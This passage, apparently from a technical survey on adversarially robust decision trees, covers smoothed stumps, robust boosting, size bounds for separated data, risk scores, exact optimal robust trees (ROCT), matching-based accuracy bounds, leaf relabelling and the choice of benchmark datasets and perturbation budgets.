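| Dataset | Norm and radius | Wang and colleagues | Boosted smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ℓ1, 1.0 | 98.5%, 64.2% | 100.0%, 83.9% |
| Breast cancer | ℓ2, 0.7 | 91.2%, 60.6% | 100.0%, 82.5% |
| Diabetes | ℓ1, 0.05 | 72.7%, 68.2% | 77.9%, 72.1% |
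| MNIST, 1 or 5 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 95.6%, 63.4% | 99.2%, 96.3% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 86.3%, 23.0% | 96.3%, 89.6% |

These certificates are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results above. If every pixel of an MNIST image changes by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.8 covers changes of only about 0.029 per pixel, a tenth of the usual ℓ∞ budget.

The method also covers data with both numerical and categorical features. On census data, the smoothed stumps had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 77.5%. If the attacker could change any one of the eight categorical features and move the numerical ones by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the certified balanced accuracy was 53.9%, slightly above the 50% that a constant prediction would get.

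Smoothing makes stumps harder to interpret, because no single comparison with a threshold decides the outcome. With strong noise, training even chose thresholds outside the range of the data, which would not split the data without the noise. The exact calculation also works only for stumps, because the trees in a general ensemble share features, so their outputs are not independent.

### Boosting methods since 2022

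Guo and colleagues train trees on worst-case errors and combine them into a boosted ensemble called PRAdaBoost. They report that their methods match or exceed other provably robust methods and run fastest. In their 2025 experiments, Gerlach and colleagues still used the two 2019 methods to represent robust boosting. They explain that exact worst-case scoring would take too much computation for gradient-boosted trees, so only approximations exist.

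In 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev returned to training on attacks. They ran Square Attack once on their phishing model, added altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set, and retrained XGBoost. Its average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.362 to 0.755, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. However, they tested the model with the same attack they had trained it on, so its exact robust accuracy could be much lower. Retraining lowered its accuracy under ZOO, the other attack they tried, from 0.977 to 0.928. Unlike adversarial boosting, this procedure does not generate new attacks as the ensemble changes.

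The per-tree bound has also been used for *recourse*, which means giving rejected loan applicants a feasible change that would reverse the decision. RABIT, a boosting method from 2025, adds the worst reachable leaf of each tree, as Andriushchenko and Hein do. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sum can never show that a rejected applicant has recourse, because doing nothing is always feasible and the worst case is therefore at least as bad as the rejection itself. The paper's own method commits each applicant to one side of a split in every tree and then counts only leaves compatible with the earlier choices, so the leaves in the sum can't contradict one another as they do in the two-stump example. For robustness, this gives an attack rather than a defence, because it proves that one particular change succeeds but can't rule out all the others.

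Recourse and robustness also conflict when applicants can lie. Hossain and colleagues gave 99% of rejected applicants in the FICO credit dataset a feasible way to reverse the decision, up from 90%, at equal accuracy. If those applicants could fake the required changes instead of making them, nearly all of them could evade the model.

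## How small a robust tree can be: theorems and exact optimisation

Greedy training and boosting produce robust models, but they don't show whether a smaller model would do as well. Theorems can establish this for a whole class of data, and exact solvers can do so for one dataset by finding the best tree of a given depth. So far, the size bounds in the theorems are far larger than the trees that work in practice, and the solvers can prove a tree optimal only if it has very few splits.

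### Separated data can still need a huge tree

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies *r-separated* data, in which any two points with different labels lie at least $2r$ apart in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker with a budget below $r$ can't move two such points to the same place, so some classifier gets every point right under attack, though it may not be a small tree.

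For r-separated data with $d$ features, each between −1 and 1, there is always a tree of depth at most $6d/r$ that makes no training errors. The proof places thresholds on every feature at a regular spacing $\Delta$ of at least $r$ but less than $2r$. Two points with different labels differ by at least $2r$ in some feature, so a threshold on that feature falls between them. A tree that tests every threshold therefore sends them to different leaves. Each feature needs at most $6/r$ thresholds, so the depth is at most $6d/r$.

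Moshkovitz and colleagues add that this tree is robust at the training points, within a radius that depends on the grid spacing $\Delta$. The tree fails if points from both classes can be perturbed into the same grid cell, which is impossible when $2\varepsilon+\Delta<2r$. With $\Delta=r$, the tree withstands perturbation budgets $\varepsilon$ below $r/2$, and a finer grid brings this limit arbitrarily close to $r$.

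The bound doesn't grow with the number of training points, but it is very loose. In a breast cancer dataset with nine features, each scaled from 0 to 1, the closest patients with different diagnoses are 0.11 apart. This gives $r=0.11$ on the theorem's scale and a maximum depth of 491. A tree trained on this data with the robust splits of Chen and colleagues has about seven splits and classifies 94% of test inputs correctly.

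No general theorem can do much better, because some separated data needs an exponentially large tree. The proof uses the parity function, where the points are all combinations of −1 and 1 over $d$ features and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. Points with opposite labels are 2 apart, the largest separation possible. But fixing the values of $d-1$ or fewer features leaves equal numbers of points with each label, so a leaf does no better than chance unless its path tests every feature. To reach an accuracy of $0.5+\alpha$, a tree needs at least $\alpha 2^d$ nodes. With 20 features, 60% accuracy requires more than 100,000 nodes.

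A neural network with about 60 hidden units can compute the same parity and withstand any given budget below 1. Two units per feature round the perturbed value back to −1 or 1, and another 20 turn the sum of the rounded values into alternating labels. This does not show that training would find those weights. Parity therefore requires a large tree because of the form of trees, and requiring robustness does not make the tree any larger.

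Diagonal boundaries cause a similar problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues place groups of four points at intervals along a diagonal line, two just above it with one label and two just below it with the other. A threshold cuts through at most a few points and leaves the rest evenly mixed, so a tree of size $s$ classifies at most $n/2+4s$ of $n$ points correctly. The tree therefore needs a size of at least $n/10$ to reach 90% accuracy, whereas a single network unit that adds the two features classifies every point correctly.

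### Linear margins and risk scores

Small robust models are possible under the stronger assumption that the data is *linearly separable with margin γ*. This means that there are weights $w_i$, whose absolute values sum to 1, such that the weighted sum of the features is at least $\gamma$ for every positive point and at most $-\gamma$ for every negative one. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change this sum by at most $\varepsilon$, so the linear classifier withstands any budget below $\gamma$. Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that a list of threshold conditions can approximate this classifier.

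They call the list a *risk score*, after the scoring sheets that doctors use. Their algorithm, BBM-RS, produced one that predicts whether a bank's customer will open an account after a marketing call. The score starts at −7. It rises by 4 if the bank has called the customer before, and by another 4 if an employment index is falling fast enough. It also rises by 2 for each of these conditions that is met: the customer is at least 75, the call was in the first quarter, and the previous call succeeded. The prediction is yes if the total is positive.

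A risk score is an ensemble of stumps with small whole-number weights. It also counts as a decision tree that tests the same condition at every node of a level, but that tree could have up to $2^T$ leaves for $T$ different conditions. A person can still work through the score by adding the weights of the conditions that hold.

The proof begins by showing that at least one feature predicts the label better than chance. Suppose the features are all −1 or 1, with signs flipped where necessary so that no weight is negative. At each point, the features that match the label must outweigh the others by at least $\gamma$, so they carry at least $(1+\gamma)/2$ of the total weight. The weighted average of the features' accuracies is therefore at least $(1+\gamma)/2$, so at least one feature is that accurate. For example, if the label is the majority vote of three features, then $\gamma=1/3$ and some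 feature must be right at least two thirds of the time. This bound is reached on the six combinations where the vote isn't unanimous, since each feature is right on exactly four of them. For continuous features, the argument uses thresholds in place of the features themselves.

This holds however the points are weighted, which is what boosting needs. In each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the points that are hard to get right, finds the best condition for the new weights and adds it to the list. To bring the error down to $\eta$, it needs a number of conditions of order

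$$T\sim\frac{1}{\gamma^{2}}\log\frac{1}{\eta},$$

regardless of the number of features. For an ordinary greedily grown tree, the corresponding size is $(1/\eta)^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$. With a margin of 0.33 and an error of 10%, that is more than a billion before constants, and the theorem doesn't make the tree robust.

The risk score is robust because every condition has the form "feature at least θ" and a positive weight, so raising a feature can never lower the score. The worst attack therefore lowers every feature of a positive input by $\varepsilon$, or raises every feature of a negative one by $\varepsilon$, which solves the inner maximisation of the min-max objective without a search. If the algorithm shifts each training point by $\gamma/2$ towards the other class, the shifted data still has a margin of at least $\gamma/2$. If the score classifies a shifted point correctly, it also classifies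 the original point correctly under any attack within $\gamma/2$. Halving the margin quadruples the number of conditions. In general, withstanding a budget $\tau$ leaves a margin of $\gamma-\tau$, so the number of conditions grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches $\gamma$.

### The bounds on real data

Real datasets are rarely linearly separable. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore removed the points that a linear classifier got wrong and measured the margin of the rest. The table compares the number of conditions from the formula, for 10% error and ignoring constants, with the number that BBM-RS used when trained on the complete data. (Features run from 0 to 1. On the scale of the theorem the margins would double and the estimates would fall by a factor of four.)

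| Dataset | Points removed | Margin γ | Conditions, formula | Conditions, trained | Clean accuracy | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 10% | 0.33 | 21 | 8.0 | 90% | 89% |
| Credit risk | 30% | 0.33 | 21 | 11.8 | 72% | 52% |
| Reoffending | 35% | 0.20 | 58 | 7.6 | 66% | 54% |
| Mushrooms | 0% | 0.02 | 5,800 | 9.9 | 97% | 52% |
| Census income | 16% | 0.001 | 2.3 million | 6.0 | 81% | 76% |
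| Breast cancer | 3% | 0.0003 | 26 million | 11.0 | 96% | 65% |
| Spam | 6% | 0.000002 | 580 billion | 5.6 | 79% | 61% |

The formula gives a readable size only for the datasets with large margins, and making the score robust at $\gamma/2$ would raise 21 conditions to about 85. For breast cancer, the size it gives is more than two million times too large. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest point, so a single email can determine it for a dataset of thousands. A small margin also shrinks the guaranteed radius, which on spam is one millionth of a feature's range. Moshkovitz and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition than linear separability would give similar guarantees. These figures suggest that a useful condition would have to tolerate a few points near the boundary.

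Some of the removals are unavoidable with any model. The reoffending data has 12 yes-or-no features, and 852 men share the same values for all of them. Of these, 542 reoffended within two years and 310 did not, so every classifier makes at least 310 mistakes on this group, with or without an attacker.

The experiment covered 13 datasets and four kinds of model: ordinary trees, the robust trees of Chen and colleagues, BBM-RS, and LCPA, an older method that trains risk scores without accounting for attacks. The robust methods used an attack budget of 0.05 in training. Each cell below gives the number of splits or conditions, the clean accuracy, and the average distance to the nearest input with a different prediction.

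| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Robust tree | LCPA | BBM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 154, 92%, 0.00 | 72, 87%, 0.04 | 29.5, 88%, 0.02 | 5.6, 79%, 0.05 |
| Heart disease | 20.3, 76%, 0.23 | 13.6, 79%, 0.31 | 11.9, 82%, 0.14 | 9.5, 82%, 0.32 |
| Ionosphere | 11.3, 89%, 0.15 | 8.6, 92%, 0.25 | 17.9, 88%, 0.07 | 6.8, 86%, 0.28 |
| Diabetes | 31.2, 74%, 0.08 | 27.9, 73%, 0.08 | 6.0, 76%, 0.09 | 2.1, 65%, 0.15 |
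| Car evaluation | 59.3, 97%, 0.50 | 28.2, 96%, 0.50 | 10.1, 91%, 0.19 | 8.7, 77%, 0.50 |

BBM-RS had the fewest conditions on nine of the 13 datasets and the largest average distance, sometimes tied, on 11. On heart disease, it matched the best accuracy and had the largest distance with fewer than ten conditions. It was less accurate than the ordinary tree by 13 percentage points on spam and 20 on car evaluation.

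The distances make very simple models look good, because an input must usually move far to change the prediction of a model that rarely changes it. On diabetes, BBM-RS has the largest distance but is no more accurate than always predicting the more common label. On spam, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.25 cut the risk score from 22.5 conditions to 2.3 and raised the average distance from 0.006 to 0.33. Many of the ties at 0.50 come from datasets with only yes-or-no features, where trees put the threshold halfway between 0 and 1. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not report robust accuracy or test a neural network, so the experiment can't show whether a short risk score performs as well as a neural network.

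### Training the best robust tree exactly

*Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) introduces ROCT, a method that finds the tree of a given depth with the fewest worst-case errors on the training data. ROCT chooses all the splits together, so it also solves the XOR problem, on which greedy training fails.

The min-max objective looks too hard for this, because every candidate tree would need its own search for the worst attack on every point. With 0/1 loss, the inner problem almost disappears. A change to the input matters only if it leads to another leaf, so the attacker chooses among the leaves within reach. The loss is 1 if any of them has the wrong label and 0 otherwise. Writing $T(x_i)$ for the leaves within reach of point $i$ and $c_t$ for the label of leaf $t$, the objective becomes

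$$\min_{\text{tree}}\;\sum_i\;\bigvee_{t\in T(x_i)}\big[c_t\neq y_i\big],$$

where $\bigvee$ means "or". This is a single minimisation. It needs a variable $e_i$ for each point that must equal 1 if a wrong leaf is within reach. The solver keeps every other $e_i$ at 0 on its own, since it is minimising their sum.

In the MILP version, $a_{jm}$ equals 1 if split $m$ tests feature $j$, and $b_m$ is its threshold. Two more variables record whether the attacker can send point $i$ left or right at that split. Both can be 1 at once, which never happens when training an ordinary tree. For an ℓ∞ budget, the program is

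$$\begin{aligned}
\min\;\;&\textstyle\sum_i e_i\\
\text{subject to}\;\;&\textstyle\sum_j a_{jm}=1 &&\text{for each split } m,\\
&\textstyle\sum_j a_{jm}(x_{ij}-\varepsilon)\le b_m\;\Rightarrow\; s^{\text{left}}_{im}=1,\\
&\textstyle\sum_j a_{jm}(x_{ij}+\varepsilon)> b_m\;\Rightarrow\; s^{\text{right}}_{im}=1,\\
&\text{leaf } t \text{ within reach and } c_t\neq y_i\;\Rightarrow\; e_i=1.
\end{aligned}$$

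Each implication can be written as a linear constraint. For example, for a point of class 0 and a leaf below two splits, the last implication becomes $e_i\ge s_{i1}+s_{i2}+c_t-2$, which forces an error only if the point can take both branches leading to the leaf and the leaf predicts class 1.

For a tree with one split on the six points from the first section (class 0 at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, class 1 at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, $\varepsilon=0.1$), a threshold of 0.50 gives $e_i=1$ for the points at 0.45 and 0.55, because a perturbation can move either one across the threshold. A threshold of 0.34 gives $e_i=1$ only for the point at 0.45, so the solver picks 0.34 without needing an impurity score.

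ROCT also has a *maximum satisfiability* (MaxSAT) version. A MaxSAT solver sets variables to true or false so that every hard clause holds and as many soft clauses as it can manage also hold. The rules of the tree become hard clauses, and each point $i$ adds a soft clause, "point $i$ is not an error". A true-or-false variable can't hold a continuous threshold, so Vos and Verwer use one variable for each value at which some point's reach begins or ends. The point at 0.45 contributes 0.35 and 0.55. An ordering rule, like the one in the exact attack on ensembles, keeps these variables consistent.

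The number of constraints doubles with each extra level of depth. For 5,000 points and depth 3, the continuous version has on the order of 40,000 constraints, and the true-or-false version has that many for each feature. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the size of the program.

### Solving times and results

Vos and Verwer tested six versions of ROCT on eight datasets of 277 to 6,497 rows, with three budgets for each dataset and 30 minutes per run for every method. At depth 3, a MaxSAT solver called LSU found good trees fastest. The MILP solver took about 1,000 seconds to catch up when it started from scratch, but only about 10 seconds when it started from a tree trained with GROOT, the fast greedy method. After 30 minutes, the versions had nearly the same training error.

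Proving a tree optimal was much harder than finding it. With two hours per tree, LSU proved optimality on most datasets only up to depth 2, which allows three splits, and on some up to depth 4. These proofs gave the first measurement of how much accuracy greedy robust training loses. In most cases, GROOT's accuracy under attack on the training data was within 5% of the optimum, and at worst it was about 87% of the optimum. Greedy training can fail completely on XOR, but it did not fail that badly on any of these datasets.

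The test results below are robust accuracies. The ROCT column is the MILP version that starts from GROOT's tree, and cross-validation chose the depth.

| Dataset | ε | More common label | Ordinary tree | GROOT | ROCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes (forged or genuine) | 0.07 | 55.5% | 66.5% | 77.5% | 82.2% |
| Breast cancer | 0.28 | 65.0% | 9.5% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Ionosphere | 0.20 | 64.1% | 31.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
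| Cylinder bands (printing faults) | 0.28 | 64.3% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Wine | 0.02 | 63.3% | 60.2% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 65.1% | 45.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% |

Over all 24 combinations of dataset and budget, ordinary trees averaged 38.8%, TREANT 69.2%, GROOT 72.6%, LSU 72.9% and this version of ROCT 73.5%. TREANT often ran out of time and was replaced by a constant prediction. The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so ROCT's 0.9-point lead over GROOT is not convincing on its own, though ROCT also had the better average rank. Always predicting the more common label would average about 66%, so the best robust trees gain only seven or eight points over a model with no splits.

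A tree that is optimal on the training data also may not be the best on new data. On the wine dataset, GROOT beat ROCT on the test set at the smallest budget. On the cylinder bands dataset, ROCT's lead of nearly 11 points amounts to six of 56 test inputs. Vos and Verwer recommend ROCT for datasets of up to a few thousand rows and tens of features.

### A limit that applies to every model

No model can classify both middle points of the six-point example correctly under attack, because their ε-boxes overlap. Vos and Verwer use this observation to derive an upper bound on the robust accuracy of any model, including trees and neural networks.

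Draw a line between every two points whose labels differ and whose ε-boxes overlap, which under the ℓ∞ norm means that they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Each line stands for a conflict that costs at least one error, but the number of lines overstates the damage, because one error can settle several conflicts. So choose as many lines as possible that have no point in common. This is a *maximum matching*. Its pairs don't share points, so each pair costs an error of its own. If the matching $M$ has $|M|$ pairs among $n$ points,

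$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;1-\frac{|M|}{n}.$$

For the six points with $\varepsilon=0.1$, there is one conflict, so no model, including a deeper tree or a neural network, can get more than five right. The stump at 0.34 reaches this limit. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, there are three conflicts: 0.45 with 0.55, 0.45 with 0.80, and 0.20 with 0.55. The largest matching has two pairs (0.45 with 0.80 and 0.20 with 0.55), so the limit is four out of six, and a stump at 0.50 reaches it.

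This bound is the tightest possible for a given set of points. Every line joins a class 0 point to a class 1 point, and for such graphs König's theorem guarantees a set of $|M|$ points that touches every line. Removing these points removes every conflict, so a classifier can give the correct label to the whole box around each remaining point. The bound places no limit on the classifier's complexity, so reaching it may require an extremely complicated boundary. If the data is r-separated and $\varepsilon$ is below $r$, there are no conflicts and the bound is 100%.

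The bound can also speed up ROCT. Vos and Verwer suggest starting the solver with constraints that count at least one point in each conflicting pair as an error.

On the training data, optimal trees of depth 1 or 2 came close to the bound in some cases. Vos and Verwer chose three budgets that would lower the bound about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way from its starting value to the share of the more common label. For breast cancer, ionosphere and diabetes, the bound starts at 100% and falls to roughly 91%, 82% and 74% at the three budgets. ROCT's test scores were 87%, 82% and 77% on breast cancer and 85%, 85% and 78% on ionosphere. A score on a small test set can exceed a bound calculated on a larger set of points. A neural network could therefore gain little on either dataset at the two larger budgets.

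On diabetes, ROCT scored 65% at all three budgets, far below the bound. A better robust model may exist, but the gap probably overstates how much better it could be. A model that classified every training point correctly would have to memorise which patients have diabetes even where the measurements hardly predict it. In later tests by Vos and Verwer, a random forest classified only 77% of unaltered diabetes inputs correctly, so the highest realistic accuracy is well below the bound. More data would also lower the bound, because extra points fill the space between the classes and create new conflicts.

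### Relabelling the leaves of a finished tree

Finding the best whole tree takes exponential time, but finding the best leaf labels for fixed splits does not. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, use the same matching argument with one change. They draw a line between two points with different labels if an attacker can move both into the same leaf, because the leaf's single label must be wrong for one of them. They then find the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every line, ignore those points, and give each leaf the label of the remaining points that can reach it. This maximises robust accuracy on the training data for those splits without checking every labelling, of which a tree with 32 leaves has more than four billion.

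Suppose an ordinary algorithm has split the six points at 0.34 and 0.50 and labelled the leaves 0, 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker can move the points at 0.45 and 0.55 into either of the two right-hand leaves, so it can make the tree misclassify both, and the robust accuracy is four out of six. The point at 0.45 conflicts with all three class 1 points, so ignoring it removes every conflict. The middle leaf's label then changes to 1. Both sides of the split at 0.50 now predict the same class, so removing that split leaves the optimal stump at 0.34.

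Relabelling can't repair a badly placed threshold. A tree with a single split at 0.50 gets at most four out of six, whatever its labels. But adding splits before relabelling never lowers robust accuracy on the training data, because dividing a leaf can separate two conflicting points and cannot create a new conflict. With fine enough leaves, only conflicts between overlapping boxes would remain, and the tree would reach the limit for all models.

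Vos and Verwer tested relabelling on ten datasets with budgets from 0.005 to 0.1. The single trees had a depth of 5 (at most 32 leaves) and the ensembles had 100 trees. The table shows the models' average robust accuracies, which Vos and Verwer computed with exact attacks. Always predicting the more common label would average 64.3%.

| Model | Original labels | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 62.8% | 74.8% |
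| GROOT tree | 76.1% | 77.8% |
| Boosted trees | 55.7% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary random forest | 61.2% | 76.0% |
| GROOT random forest | 73.7% | 79.9% |

Changing only the labels gives an ordinary tree most of the benefit of robust training. Relabelled GROOT trees do better still, because their robust splits produce leaves better suited to relabelling. On average, the best forest is only about two points ahead of the best single tree. The lead is larger on some datasets, such as breast cancer (95.2% against 92.2%), but on sonar the single tree is ahead.

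Some of the gains in robust accuracy come from trees that predict the same label for every input. On a dataset about which chemicals biodegrade, relabelling raised the ordinary tree's robust accuracy from 29.2% to 66.1%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to the same 66.1%, which is the share of the more common label. On wine, relabelling cut an ordinary forest's clean accuracy from 78.6% to 49.8%, worse than a constant prediction. Clean accuracy fell in about two thirds of the cases and rose in some of the others.

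### Robust relabelling and ordinary pruning

Relabelling prunes a tree whenever neighbouring leaves end up with the same label. *Cost-complexity pruning*, the standard method, merges leaves if they add too little training accuracy to justify the extra size. In Vos and Verwer's comparison on the diabetes dataset, both methods improved on unpruned trees, with standard pruning giving better clean accuracy and relabelling better robust accuracy. Standard pruning keeps a split that classifies many training points correctly even if they all lie close to the threshold, whereas relabelling would often merge the two sides.

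*Adversarial pruning* removes the smallest set of training points needed to ensure that no boxes with different labels overlap, then trains an ordinary model on the rest. It did not improve the robustness of single trees, whose average robust accuracy was 62.6% with pruning and 62.8% without it. An ordinary algorithm can still split on a feature in which two remaining points are almost equal, even if they are far apart in another.

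Vos and Verwer also tried using the size of the matching to choose each split as the tree grows. The resulting trees were about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees, but training on 2,000 points took more than an hour, whereas relabelling a finished tree takes seconds.

### Later work on optimal robust trees

*Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) uses exact optimisation to train trees that withstand changes in the data between training and use. Their worst-case accuracy was up to 12.48% higher than that of optimal trees trained without regard to such shifts. The method does not defend against an attacker who alters each input separately.

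Exact training has remained a method for small problems. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared robust training methods based on greedy splits, boosting and random noise. Even one of these, TREANT, usually failed to finish within their 48-hour limit on the three largest datasets, which they had capped at 10,000 rows. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites ROCT and robust relabelling.

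Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a reason to doubt that one small model can be robust when features are yes-or-no answers. They study rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules. Suppose the first rule predicts class 0 whenever two conditions hold. An attacker who can flip two answers can make any class 1 input satisfy it, so robust accuracy can't exceed the share of class 0. Their theorem extends this argument to longer lists and implies that a short rule list can be robust only if one class is much more common. The result depends on the attacker being able to flip answers completely. Under an ℓ∞ budget below 0.5, the attacker couldn't change any of the rule list's predictions, because no answer could cross a threshold halfway between 0 and 1.

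Their remedy is to keep a *Rashomon set*, all the models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best, and to switch to another one after detecting an attack. This helps against an attacker who keeps using changes made to fool the old tree, but it doesn't raise the new tree's robust accuracy against someone who knows that tree. Each additional tree an institution discloses also reveals more about the training data.

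The same Rashomon set could replace a robust solver, because one could list the near-optimal ordinary trees and keep the most robust. Hsu and colleagues report that a related study from 2026 found individual trees in Rashomon sets that performed as well as trees optimised directly for robustness and similar goals. This approach can work only if some robust tree is also nearly the most accurate on clean data. In the six-point example, the robust stump gives up a sixth of its clean accuracy, so a search with the usual tolerance of one to three percentage points would miss it.

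## Benchmark datasets, perturbation budgets and tests of trees against trees

Researchers usually test robust trees on the same few public datasets, many of which describe things nobody would have a reason to disguise, such as tumours or radar echoes. Vos and Verwer chose the datasets for their GROOT experiments so that others could compare results, and they acknowledge that the data was not collected for research on attacks. Yet the choice of dataset and perturbation budget can determine which training method looks best and whether robust training seems worthwhile.

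### The usual datasets

The row counts in the table include both training and test data. Researchers normally scale features to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a feature's range. Where the table lists several budgets for one dataset, they come from different papers.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Benign or malignant | 683 | 10 | 0.3 |
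| Diabetes | Diabetes or not | 768 | 8 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Ionosphere | Good or bad radar return | 351 | 34 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Spambase | Spam email or not | 4,601 | 57 | 0.1 |
| Cod-RNA | Type of RNA sequence | 331,152 | 8 | 0.2, 0.025 |
| Adult (census) | Income above $50,000 | 45,222 | 14 | no custom |
| MNIST pair | Digit 1 or 5 | 14,190 | 784 | 0.3 |
| MNIST pair | Digit 2 or 6 | 13,866 | 784 | 0.3 |
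| Fashion-MNIST pair | Sandal or sneaker | 14,000 | 784 | 0.1 |
| Road signs | Speed limit 100 or roadworks | 5,580 | 3,072 | 0.031 |
| Road signs | Speed limit 30 or 70 | 3,870 | 3,072 | 0.031 |
| Ijcnn1 | Engine misfires | 141,691 | 22 | 0.1 |
| Sensorless | Motor faults (11 classes) | 58,509 | 48 | 0.05 |
| Webspam | Spam web pages | 350,000 | 254 | 0.05 |
| Covtype | Forest cover (7 classes) | 581,000 | 54 | 0.2 |
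| HIGGS | Particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | All ten digits | 70,000 | 784 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ten kinds of clothing | 70,000 | 784 | 0.1 |

Papers sometimes use the same name for different datasets. Chen and colleagues used a breast cancer dataset with ten features, while Vos and Verwer used one with 569 patients and 30 features. In some papers "wine" means 6,497 wines with quality scores, and in others it means 178 wines from three grape varieties.

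On the smallest datasets, a method can gain several percentage points by luck. Chen and colleagues' ionosphere test set has 70 inputs, so each input counts for 1.4 points, and a robust accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about four points. The breast cancer test set has 137 inputs, so a robust accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Cod-RNA has 271,617 test inputs, so the standard error is below a tenth of a point.

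Old benchmark choices persist partly because researchers reuse trained models as well as data. In 2025, Chandra and colleagues used ten tree ensembles from Chen and colleagues' 2019 experiments, one ordinary and one robust for each of five datasets. The ensembles ranged from four trees for the breast cancer dataset to 1,000 for telling the digits 2 and 6 apart.

### Budgets set by custom

Chen and colleagues treat ε as a setting of the training algorithm, and on several datasets their ensembles could be fooled by changes that were, on average, much smaller than ε. They trained the robust cod-RNA ensemble with a budget of 0.2, but the average change needed to fool it ($r^*$) was only 0.054. On covtype, ijcnn1 and HIGGS, the average $r^*$ was also less than half the training budget. Robust training also lowered clean accuracy on cod-RNA from 96.5% to 88.0%.

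Andriushchenko and Hein later cut the budget to 0.025 for cod-RNA and 0.05 for diabetes, so that robust models could keep a clean accuracy close to that of ordinary models. For images, they used the same budgets as earlier research on neural networks. Lowering a budget until the defence works makes defences easier to compare, but it makes the attacker's permitted strength depend on the defence.

Vos and Verwer used a budget of 0.1 on all 14 datasets in their GROOT experiments. In their later paper on optimal trees, they call such choices arbitrary, including their own. They computed the upper bound on the robust accuracy of any model and found that a budget of 0.1 doesn't lower this bound on cylinder bands, a dataset about printing faults. On a dataset about blood donors, they found that no model can do better than always predicting the more common label.

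This changes the meaning of a tie in the GROOT experiments. On the blood donor data, ordinary trees, GROOT and the four-reply score all had a robust accuracy of 76.9%, and TREANT had 76.2%. At the time, Vos and Verwer explained that some features separate the donors by more than the budget. But a constant prediction also scores 76.2%, so there was probably almost nothing to gain. (Cross-validation uses a different tree for each fifth of the data, so its average can slightly exceed a bound on any single model.)

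### One ε, many meanings

Even after every feature is scaled to the same range, a change of a given size can be easier to make in one feature than in another. In the diabetes data, ages run from 21 to 81 and the number of pregnancies from 0 to 17. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of up to three years in a patient's age but less than one pregnancy. A budget of 0.2 allows up to 12 years and three pregnancies.

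The range also depends on the two most extreme values. If most payments are below 200 euros but one is 20,000, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 200 euros, enough to turn almost any ordinary payment into any other. Chen and colleagues point out that giving each feature its own budget removes the need for scaling. GROOT and TREANT accept separate limits, but most comparisons use a single budget for all features.

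A perturbation budget below 0.5, whether 0.01 or 0.3, cannot move a binary feature across a split at 0.5. In covtype, 44 of the 54 features are binary, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can use only the other ten. MNIST is similar, since most of its pixels are fully black or fully white.

For a feature with $c$ categories, numbered in order and scaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring codes are $1/(c-1)$ apart. A threshold halfway between them therefore withstands any change below

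$$\frac{1}{2(c-1)}.$$

With two categories this is 0.5, but with 41 it is 0.0125. On census data, a budget of 0.05 could change a person's recorded country to one two places along in the list, but could not change the answer to a yes-or-no question. The robustness of a yes-or-no split comes from the way researchers code the answer, and it offers no protection against someone who lies on the form.

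### Models that always give the same answer

As ε grows, perturbations can move more training points across each threshold, so fewer splits improve worst-case performance. Eventually, robust training can produce a single leaf, which predicts the same label for every input.

A robust accuracy means little without the share of the more common label, or separate accuracies for each class. On the Haberman data about survival after breast cancer surgery, the ordinary trees, GROOT and the four-reply score all had a robust accuracy of 72.2%, while always predicting survival would score 73.5%. The problem is worse for stability, because a model that always predicts the same label scores 100%.

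### Setting ε from the attacker's success rate

Gerlach and colleagues replaced custom with a search. They use an ordinary random forest to set the budget for each dataset, and define the attacker's success rate as

$$\eta(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{\text{robust accuracy at }\varepsilon}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

The aim is to find the ε at which the success rate is 10%. A forest with a clean accuracy of 90% would then have a robust accuracy of 81%. (Their written definition of adversarial accuracy also counts stable mistakes, but none of their reported values exceeds the clean accuracy, so they appear to have counted only correct predictions.)

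The search begins with a guess at the perturbation budget. For each test input, an exact solver checks whether a change of that size can flip the forest's prediction. The algorithm then adjusts the guess by Newton's method, or by interpolating between a budget that is too small and one that is too large. It stores the smallest harmful change found for each input, so in later rounds it only checks inputs for which the new guess is smaller than that change. It stops when the success rate is within two percentage points of the target, or when the budgets on either side of the target are about a millionth apart.

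Gerlach and colleagues kept the target low because a detector is likely to flag large changes. Studies they cite report detection rates above 80% on images and up to 98% on tabular data. Gerlach and colleagues limited the three largest datasets to 10,000 rows. The budgets below are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
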